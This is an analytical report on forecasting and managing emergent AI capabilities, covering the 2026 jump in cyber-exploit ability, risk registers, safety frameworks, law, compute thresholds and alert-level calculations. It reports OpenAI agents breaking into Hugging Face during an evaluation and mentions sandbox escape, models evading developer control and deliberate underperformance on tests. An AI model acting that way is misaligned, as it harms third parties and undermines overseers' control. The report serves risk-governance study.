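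The estimated speed of progress also depends on how much computing the testers allow. AISI based its trend on tests that allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, reports that for models of the past year the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. At the frontier, the larger limit raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Some of the surprise in April may therefore have come from tests that had been underestimating the best models, especially newer ones.

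One measure shows no break in the trend. Anthropic tests how much money its models could steal, in simulation, from programs that hold funds on a blockchain. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. According to Cheng and colleagues, the amount Anthropic's models can steal in this test has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before. Mythos Preview was roughly in line with the faster trend. But the updated test contains only 12 targets, so one or two valuable ones can change the total a lot.

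### Later readings of the trend

In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Later results make an isolated break less likely. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol is also far above the old trend line. The article argues that existing benchmarks had by then given enough warning of what such models could do. Earlier that month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps since its testing began.

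OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, went further. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which covers attacks on well-defended systems without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

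AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

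Experts named a test and a date beforehand and were wrong, which is better evidence of a surprise than a trend line fitted afterwards. They were wrong by at least three months, since Irregular had already assessed GPT-6 Astra in September.

The test was easier than AISI had intended, however. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than planned. It also reports that AISI had switched off one important defence for technical reasons, that no human defenders were watching, and that the developers' safeguards against misuse were off. The forecast may therefore have missed partly because the network was weaker than the forecasters had in mind. But the setup mistake does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that both newer models solved.

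AISI sees no sign of a slowdown. It called the rate of progress since April "striking", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But it has not published a new doubling time with this result, and one network that went from never solved to always solved isn't enough to calculate one.

### What caused the jump

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." This is plausible because writing an exploit is much like fixing a bug. Both require a programmer to understand code closely, guess how it behaves, run it and try again.

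The contrary suspicion is that Anthropic trained the model on cyberattacks directly. Developers often improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Exploits suit this method because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is an enormous amount of public software to practise on. Anthropic also had cyber tests from its safety work, which it could have turned into training tasks. On this view, the uneven improvement is evidence of direct training. Training a bigger model usually brings moderate gains in most subjects, whereas Mythos Preview improved dramatically in cyberattacks and much less in most other areas.

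The suspicion is an inference, made without knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model. The uneven pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general improvement in programming could produce the same spike in exploits. All-or-nothing scoring can turn a moderate gain on each step of an exploit into a large gain in the overall score.

The word "explicitly" also allows for a case between the two accounts. Anthropic could have trained the model heavily on finding and repairing flaws without rewarding it for exploits. The exploits would then be untargeted in a narrow sense, but they would hardly surprise anyone who knew the training plan. Anthropic could do much to settle the matter by publishing the kinds of tasks it used, or by training two copies of a smaller model, one with security tasks and one without, and comparing their exploits.

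Models from other developers may provide indirect evidence. If targeted training matters more than size, smaller models should be able to catch up quickly once their developers copy the method. In July AISI found that the best freely downloadable model was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, four months after Opus 4.6 appeared. AISI warned that this result doesn't predict whether such models will repeat the jump to Mythos Preview. If a much smaller model made that jump after training on cyberattacks, it would show that the skill doesn't require Mythos Preview's scale.

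It is therefore uncertain whether the exploits are emergent in the strict sense. Anthropic credits them to improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which can come from post-training as well as from model size.

### Sudden, but on every list

Cyberattack was listed as a danger well before 2026, so this kind of case was foreseen. Anderljung and colleagues named it in 2023, and AISI began tracking it that year. By November 2024 AISI had published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The danger was also described in enough detail to test for, since Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 on exploits before it announced Mythos Preview.

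The change was sudden when judged by full exploits, the measure closest to the harm. These went from nearly none to a substantial share between two models released about two months apart. The average number of steps on the simulated network rose much more gradually. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that Opus 4.6 had already been a notable jump in February. A reader of that evidence would have expected further progress, but probably not 21 full exploits on ExploitBench.

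Anthropic has not published the training records needed to determine whether the capability was untargeted. The company's statement is the only first-hand evidence and deserves some weight, but it can't rule out training on closely related tasks.

The forecasts failed most clearly on timing. Mythos Preview came about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line and well ahead of both of AISI's estimates, a gap large enough to matter for how often developers should test. The forecasts extended trends across released models from different developers with different training recipes. None of them used hints or fine-tuned small models, so the case shows that one common forecasting method failed, but not whether a better one would have worked.

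The case favours the weak version of the claim that emergent capabilities are a separate class of risk, because a listed danger arrived early and assessors who relied on the trend would have underestimated it. It can neither support nor refute the strong version, because the danger was already listed. It also can't be used to estimate how often forecasts miss by this much. People discuss Mythos Preview because its results were so unusual, and a fair estimate would also have to count all the dangerous capabilities that testers tracked through the same releases and that improved roughly on schedule.

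## Deciding where unforeseen capabilities go in a risk assessment

The exploits of 2026 were a listed danger that arrived early. Missing a danger altogether is a failure at a different stage of an assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in dividing the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During identification, the assessor lists what could go wrong, and during analysis, estimates how likely and how severe each item is. Failing to foresee a kind of danger is therefore an error in identification, while misjudging only the timing of a listed danger is an error in analysis.

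The list usually takes the form of a risk register, a table in which each danger has a line with an estimate, some safeguards and a person in charge of it. An assessor could put unforeseen capabilities into the register in three ways:

- as a class of their own, beside misuse, accident and loss of control
- as a residual entry, a single line for dangers that nobody has identified yet
- as a wider range of uncertainty on every risk already on the list, with no new line

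### Counting a catastrophe twice

Suppose a company keeps a register of catastrophes that its new model might cause within a year of release. It puts the chance of a cyber catastrophe at 2% and the chance of a catastrophe from some unlisted danger at 0.2%. The total is 2.2%, if we ignore the tiny chance that both happen.

The 2% includes cases in which the model's cyber capability arrives ahead of the forecast, before the safeguards are ready. The company thinks this has a 10% chance of happening and would then mean a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the capability arrives on schedule, the chance is about 1.67%. So

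0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1.67% = 0.5% + 1.5% = 2%.

Now a colleague proposes a line called "emergence" for every catastrophe that comes from an unforeseen capability. It would cover the early arrivals (0.5%) and the unlisted dangers (0.2%), which makes 0.7%. The company could add this line in two ways:

| Line | Residual entry | "Emergence" added | "Emergence" added, cyber reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber catastrophe | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
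| Unlisted dangers | 0.2% | – | – |
| Emergence | – | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Total | 2.2% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

The total of 2.7% is wrong because the cyber catastrophes that come from early arrivals appear in both lines. For any two kinds of event A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

which here gives 2% + 0.7% − 0.5% = 2.2%.

The last column adds up correctly, but it understates the cyber risk. If the company requires extra safeguards for any line above 1.8%, the cyber line no longer qualifies, even though a cyber catastrophe is as likely as before. The people who defend a power grid need to know the full 2% risk, because they need the same backups whether or not the attacker's model was more capable than forecast.

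A wider range avoids both problems. The least certain number in the calculation is the 10% chance of an early arrival. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, so an assessor might now suspect that the chance is as high as 40%. The cyber line would be 3% at that figure and 1.67% if early arrivals never happened, so the company could write "2%, with a range from 1.7% to 3%".

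Evidence that dangers tend to arrive early should usually raise the central estimate as well as widen the range. For example, an assessor who finds 10% and 40% equally believable should use their average, 25%, which raises the central estimate for cyber to 2.5%.

### Judging the three choices

The reasons for grouping dangers in the first place were a shared cause, path to harm, measure or remedy. Double counting is a further test:

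| Test | Class of its own | Residual entry | Wider range on listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | No single cause known | Unknown | Each risk keeps its own, but forecasts may fail together |
| Path to harm | Different for each capability | Unknown | Already described |
| Measure | Possible only for the early arrivals | Judgement | Record of past forecasts |
| Remedy | Mostly the same as for the listed risks | Searching, containment, spare capacity | Earlier tests and safeguards |
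| Double counting | Likely | Avoidable if the list is clear | None |

Many unforeseen capabilities came from sources other than scale, such as new post-training or tools that users added later. They all arise because developers train models instead of designing their abilities one by one, but so do the capabilities that everybody foresaw, so this shared cause is not a reason to put unforeseen capabilities in a separate category.

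The residual entry has no known cause or path either, but it is meant only to record that the list is incomplete. Its weakness is that the 0.2% figure is a judgement. If ten models have each been in use for a year and none has caused a catastrophe of an unlisted kind, that record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of up to 26% per model. To bring the limit down to 0.2%, the company would need about 1,500 model-years without such a catastrophe. An assessor shouldn't mistake the 0.2% for a measurement because it appears in the same column as numbers based on tests.

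OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of rules for catastrophic risks, gives practical reasons for sorting risks by field. Testers can fine-tune and prompt a model to bring out the worst it can do in one field, specialists in that field can design the tests, and safeguards can be narrower and less disruptive. None of this works for a category called "emergence", because there is no field to specialise in until someone finds the capability, at which point it belongs to a field like any other capability.

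Forecasting errors may still share a cause. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's exploits to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and such improvements could bring several dangers forward at once. If two dangers in the register each have a 10% chance of arriving early, both will be early 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if one cause drives both. A company that assumed independence and had enough staff for only one emergency could be short-staffed up to ten times as often as it had planned.

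An unexpected jump in capabilities could raise several risks at once, and a reader who checks the risk register one line at a time will miss this. That is probably the best argument for treating emergence as more than a footnote to each risk. But the right response is to add a scenario that applies across the register, such as "the next model is a year ahead of schedule in everything". The scenario needs no probability of its own in the total, since every catastrophe in it already has a line. Calling the scenario "emergence" is harmless as long as nobody adds it to the other risks.

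Another argument for a separate class is that managers may ignore a residual entry that stands at 0.2% and describes no specific risk, whereas a named class would get a budget and a person to defend it. That worry is reasonable, but the company can also appoint someone to look after a residual entry.

By these tests, a capability whose timing was unforeseen belongs in the existing entry for the danger it contributes to, with a higher estimate or a wider range. An unforeseen kind of danger belongs in the residual entry because no existing entry covers it. Putting both in one category would provide no common measure or remedy and would make double counting likely. This conclusion would change if researchers found a cause specific to surprising capabilities, or a precaution that only a combined category would justify.

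### How existing lists handle the unforeseen

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put unforeseen dangers from human activity in a separate residual category. He estimated a chance of about 1 in 30 that they would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, in the next hundred years. That equals his estimate for engineered pandemics and is far above his estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000. He put the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at 1 in 10 and the total risk at about 1 in 6.

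Ord also has a line for "other" dangers from human activity, at 1 in 50, so his estimate for unforeseen dangers doesn't include known ones that were too small to list. He warns that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. An assessor can't copy the 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers into a register for AI, because it covers every technology and only the very worst outcomes. But it does show that a careful person may think the unlisted part of a total is large. Unforeseen dangers make up more than a sixth of the sum of Ord's lines, compared with an eleventh in the invented register.

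*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI system). Emergence is not one of the categories, although Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed "emergent functionality" as a separate hazard the year before. The two papers have different purposes, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds.

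Hendrycks and colleagues write that their examples of malicious use are "only those we can foresee", and that AI might help people create dangerous technology nobody can yet imagine. They think this would further increase the risk from malicious use, and they can include it there without adding a new category because malicious use is so broad. A risk register that listed each kind of attack separately would need a residual entry for the same danger.

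The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats unpredicted capabilities as a difficulty in managing every risk, comes closest to the wider range.

### What became of OpenAI's "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI initially included a residual entry for unforeseen risks but later dropped it. Its 2023 framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI wrote that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". It told its Preparedness team to watch for them, argue for new categories when necessary, and report every month to the company's leaders and board.

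The framework included a sample scorecard, with "Unknown Unknowns" as a fifth row beside the four tracked categories, rated "low" both before and after safeguards. All the entries were invented to show the format, but even with real data, "low" would have had no definite meaning in the fifth row. OpenAI had defined each level from low to critical and sketched suitable tests for the other four categories, but had done neither for unknown unknowns. The monthly duty to look for them was therefore more useful than the score.

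The phrase "unknown unknowns" is absent from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version. Its change log has twelve items and doesn't mention the removal. The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

1. Someone can identify a plausible causal path to severe harm.
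2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. The harm would be new, in the sense that existing tools without frontier AI could not bring it about in the same way.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

A danger that nobody has identified cannot meet the first two conditions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also introduced "Research Categories" for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the conditions. These include autonomous action over long periods, self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests. The categories cover dangers that are only partly understood, but only those that someone has already identified.

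A commentary on the change, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects strongly to demoting autonomy and replication, because these abilities were advancing quickly and deserved top-level tracking. The objection also matters for the residual entry, because removing a capability from the framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion, does not make it less dangerous. If the company in the example deletes a line worth 0.3% and still wants a complete total, it has to raise its figure for unlisted dangers from 0.2% to 0.5%.

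The 2025 version allows for unforeseen capabilities in other ways. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may find better ways to use the model, and says it takes this uncertainty into account, which widens the range of capabilities it considers. It also reviews its categories periodically, but the 2025 version no longer includes the monthly reports on unknown unknowns.

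The category for AI self-improvement is the closest thing in OpenAI's framework to a class for emergence. OpenAI is concerned that faster AI research could produce new capabilities and risks more quickly than its staff can identify them. Unlike a class for emergence, however, this category has a specific cause, automated research, and observable signs of when the risk is critical. One sign is progress from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An assessor who fears more frequent surprises can therefore record part of that concern as an ordinary entry in the risk assessment.

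In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this incident and early evidence about the Astra model as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

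The break-in was a serious surprise, but OpenAI had already described the underlying danger. In its 2025 cybersecurity entry, it warned that models able to act alone for long periods might get past sandboxing, the software barriers around a model, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. A residual entry would have added little, because OpenAI had already listed the danger but had no safeguard that stopped it.

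OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that OpenAI also dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. If so, the team assigned in 2023 to look for unknown unknowns no longer exists, although others may have taken over the search. This history gives some support to the argument from attention, because a residual entry that had a team working on it disappeared in 16 months without an explanation. But OpenAI could have dropped a class called "emergence" just as easily.

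The rewrite had not replaced the old thresholds by September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical cyber level and linked to the 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described layers of protection that should still limit the harm if one fails. These layers include sandboxing, monitoring and cutting off internet access during training. Such protections would help against a danger nobody has named, so they are a plausible remedy for the residual entry.

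General precautions also take substantial resources. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A company would be unlikely to accept that for a risk-assessment entry of 0.2% alone, but the same monitoring guards against cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI justified it by citing a known incident. So far, this precaution can be justified without a separate category for emergent capabilities.

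### How the law defines the risk

Lawmakers face the same choice with more at stake, because a developer's duties depend on the boundary they draw. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

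This definition comes closer than any of the lists above to making advanced capability a source of risk in its own right. But its criterion is how advanced a capability is, so one that everyone predicted years ahead counts as much as one that surprised its developer.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more concrete. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also asks developers to look for others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, uses the same four. It therefore includes manipulation, although OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own separate framework in 2025, so whether the risk is listed depends on which document an assessor reads.

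California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by outcome and pathway together. The outcome is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to it in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
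- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The outcome alone would cover dangers nobody has imagined, but the pathways limit which of them count. Suppose a model helps someone design a completely new kind of weapon that kills 60 people. The harm is large enough to count, but the case fits none of the pathways if the model stayed under its user's control. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model may also fall outside the pathways. The third pathway is the widest because it doesn't depend on which capability the model used.

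SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the EU definition also refers to reasonably foreseeable effects. Both can still cover unforeseen capabilities. A capability that arrives earlier than expected still contributes to a foreseeable danger. Even a new kind of danger that nobody foresaw counts as foreseeable if a competent developer could have thought of it. Only a danger that nobody could reasonably have anticipated is excluded, and lawyers will probably argue about which dangers those are.

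The scale of harm differs so much between these texts that their estimates can't go into one register unchanged:

| Text | Scale of harm | Kinds of danger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe harm or death for many people | Four tracked categories and a search for others |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands dead or gravely injured | Three tracked and five research categories |
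| EU AI Act | Significant effect on the EU market, with no figure | Risks specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| SB 53 | Over $1 billion, or more than 50 dead or seriously injured | Three pathways |

A cyberattack that costs $5 billion counts as a catastrophe under SB 53 if the model acted without oversight, but it is far below OpenAI's threshold. The company in the example would need to say which threshold its 2% refers to.

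*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains why a legislator might avoid a precise list. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can quickly go out of date. Because the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast, the paper recommends starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding rules over time. A broad duty to keep a model safe covers unlisted dangers without anyone having to estimate them, but a developer can honestly believe it has met the duty when it has missed something.

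### Compute thresholds and the word "frontier"

Lawmakers also have to decide which models the law covers, and they do this by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. GPT-3's training took far fewer operations than either threshold.

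A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. At the growth rate Kearns estimated, training compute rises from the European threshold to the Californian one in 1.2 years. If a model is among the largest when it crosses the EU threshold, the largest models 2.4 years later will have about 100 times its training compute. The older model will still be above the threshold, but it may no longer match the most advanced models, which the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires.

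Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, made the most thorough case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small new models outperform much larger old ones, as some Qwen3 models later did. A count of training operations also largely misses gains from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

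Hooker adds that scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its abilities, so nobody can say at what number of operations models become dangerous. This is a problem for anyone who believes that capabilities emerge unpredictably with scale but also wants a threshold based on scale, because the less predictable the capabilities are, the harder it is to justify 10²⁵ operations over 10²⁴ or 10²⁶.

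Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a compute threshold can be useful without marking the point where models become dangerous. They accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk and propose using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers know the figure before training begins, outsiders can check it, and a threshold exempts small developers who couldn't afford to train a frontier model anyway. Heim and Koessler say tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs.

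Most of Hooker's criticism does not rule out using the threshold as a filter. Unpredictability is even a reason to have one, since a model larger than any before it is a sensible place to look for abilities that no earlier model had. The EU's rule works partly as a filter, because the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The criticism that still applies is that a filter misses small models with dangerous abilities, which are harder to find once the authorities have stopped looking below the threshold.

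OpenAI's framework instead covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds, including a small model made from a larger one if the small model's abilities have risen unexpectedly. This would catch some models that a compute threshold misses. But someone has to notice the rise first, whereas applying the legal thresholds only requires knowing the size of the training run.

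Schuett and colleagues use the word "frontier" but acknowledge an objection to it by Gina Helfrich. In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Helfrich argues that people should reject the term. The metaphor comes from colonial expansion, in which settlers treated inhabited land as empty, and she thinks it casts AI companies as explorers. She also objects that it draws attention to hypothetical future systems and away from the harm that existing ones do.

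Replacing the word would address the complaint about the metaphor but would not change the register. The concern about attention is more serious. An assessor can reasonably expect many new capabilities to appear first in frontier models, but the harm may come later and from a cheaper model. A model that is no longer at the frontier can still do everything it could do before, and by then more people may have access to it. The entry in the register should therefore stay open after the model that prompted it is no longer at the frontier.

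## Setting test dates and safety margins

When a danger is already in the register, the assessor's main problem is timing, because a model may gain the capability between two tests or before the safeguards are ready. Developers usually protect against this with a safety margin, which means they act when test results reach an alert level below the level at which the danger becomes serious. To set the margin, an assessor has to estimate how far capabilities could rise before the next test, and how wrong that estimate could be.

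### Calculating an alert level

The calculation starts with a capability threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe a process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it measures anything. A developer that sets its capability threshold this early will find it harder to change the threshold after a disappointing result.

The threshold should name a capability and the safeguards that go with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model at this level needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Because this is hard to test directly,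 Anthropic tested for an easier milestone, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model fell short of the milestone, Anthropic could conclude that it was also below the threshold.

The next step is to estimate how soon a model could reach the threshold. Suppose a company wants new safeguards in place before a model can succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert two hours. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at that success rate, at 16 minutes. The threshold is 7.5 times as long, or just under three doublings away. That gives the company about 23 months if the time horizon doubles every 8 months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, but only about 14 months if it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated.

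Between tests, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(i/d), where i is the number of months between tests and d is the doubling time. Six months allows growth of 1.7 times at the slower rate and 2.4 times at the faster one. A model may also arrive ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did by about seven months. If e is the number of months by which a model might be early,

alert level = threshold ÷ 2^((i + e)/d).

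For the company's two-hour threshold, this gives:

| Doubling time | Months between tests | Months ahead of trend | Possible growth | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 | 0 | 1.7 times | 71 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 6 | 0 | 2.4 times | 50 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 6 | 7 | 6.8 times | 18 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 2 | 7 | 3.8 times | 32 minutes |

With six months between tests and an allowance for another surprise like Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.5 would be just below the alert level. If the safeguards also take three months to build, the company has to add those months to the exponent, which raises the factor to 10.6 and lowers the alert level to 11 minutes. Work on the safeguards should therefore already have begun.

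The factor of 6.8 is illustrative because Epoch AI measured the seven months on an index of many benchmarks, not on AISI's time horizon. It is also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months gives factors from 3.8 to 16, and AISI's doubling time range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives factors from 9.0 down to 6.1. An assessor should probably present the alert level as a range and act at the lower end if the harm would be severe.

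Testing more often reduces only the margin needed for growth between tests. Even a company that tested continuously would need a safety factor of 2.8 to allow for a model seven months ahead of the trend. A company that tests every model before release won't unknowingly sell a dangerous one, but it may have to hold a model back while it builds safeguards. Thieves could steal the model in the meantime, or the model could do damage during the tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

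### Developers' rules for retesting

A developer can schedule tests by date, by progress or by release. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined dates and progress. It required full testing when a model had improved at least fourfold in "effective compute" since the last full test, or when six months of advances in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement, so it counts better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Anthropic used calendar time for elicitation because it had no good way to measure gains from it.

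Tests triggered by progress become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, then accelerates to 81-fold a year. A fourfold increase takes 7.6 months at the first rate and 3.8 months at the second, whereas a fixed schedule would keep tests six months apart at both rates. But nobody knows how much a dangerous capability can rise over a fourfold step, and Anthropic called the measurement an open research question.

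The 2025 policy also had several safety margins. Testers had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round of tests. They left headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model or a thief improved a stolen copy. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit the next training step to less than the usual fourfold increase until safeguards were ready. If testers could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

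Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules set a regular schedule, but "significantly" leaves more to the company's judgement than the earlier factor of four did.

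The 2026 policy's table of thresholds has two entries for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, which the 2025 policy listed for continuing assessment without a threshold. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, but an assessor cannot calculate an alert level without a threshold.

Google DeepMind's rules come closest to the calculation above. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes their "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment. The company may test more often or change the alert threshold if progress suggests its "safety buffer" is too small. It assesses a new frontier model at its first external release and again if the model gains meaningful new capabilities or improves materially.

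The review gave these rules only 10% for evaluation frequency. It criticizes them for not defining the safety buffer or explaining how the buffer determines how often to test. It also criticizes waiting for a noticeable jump, because by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle. The second criticism seems right for any rule that relies on progress alone. A fixed maximum interval between tests would catch a jump that routine benchmarks missed, and a progress trigger could still bring the test forward.

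OpenAI's 2025 framework schedules tests by release and covers only releases that could plausibly reach a threshold, so a change that no one suspects of reaching one may not lead to a full test.

### How margins fail

Even a wide safety margin can be too small if the test result it is applied to is much too low. AISI tested Sonnet 4.5 with a simple agent setup and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, the measured horizon of frontier models was about one-seventh of what it was under the later limit of 50 million. An error of this size would use up the whole 6.8-fold margin on the day of the test. The error for Sonnet 4.5 may be smaller, because recent models gain more from extra tokens. On its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep improving beyond that.

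Raising the limit causes a different problem. AISI reports that without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit in place, and the sixth on every attempt without it. A model that solves the hardest tasks could be far below a higher threshold or already at it, so an assessor should treat the model as above the alert level until a harder test shows otherwise. It also makes sense to run each model twice, once with a fixed limit to estimate the trend and once with a generous limit to measure the distance to the threshold.

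A margin can also fail because the developer releases a later, stronger version than the one outsiders tested, as happened with Mythos Preview. Developers should therefore test the version customers will receive, and test again whenever they update it.

After release, users can get more out of a model with better tools or longer runs. Anthropic left a safety margin for later improvement, although it conceded that future gains are very difficult to estimate. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can test it again and tighten access. The developer cannot tighten access once people have downloaded the parameters, so the margin for a downloadable model has to cover every improvement users make for as long as they keep using it.

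### From a small test to mass use

The margin discussed so far concerns what a model can do, but a developer also needs to know how often a released model will do something harmful that its training should prevent. A test may contain a thousand prompts, while users send billions a day. If a model passes all thousand, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or three million failures in a billion prompts.

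Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from small tests. For each prompt they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that nearly always get a refusal still have a small p above zero. The researchers turn it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

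which rises as p rises. They then assume that for the riskiest prompts, the share S of prompts above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the score of the worst prompt among n:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of p, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Here is an invented case in which the factor is one half:

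| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

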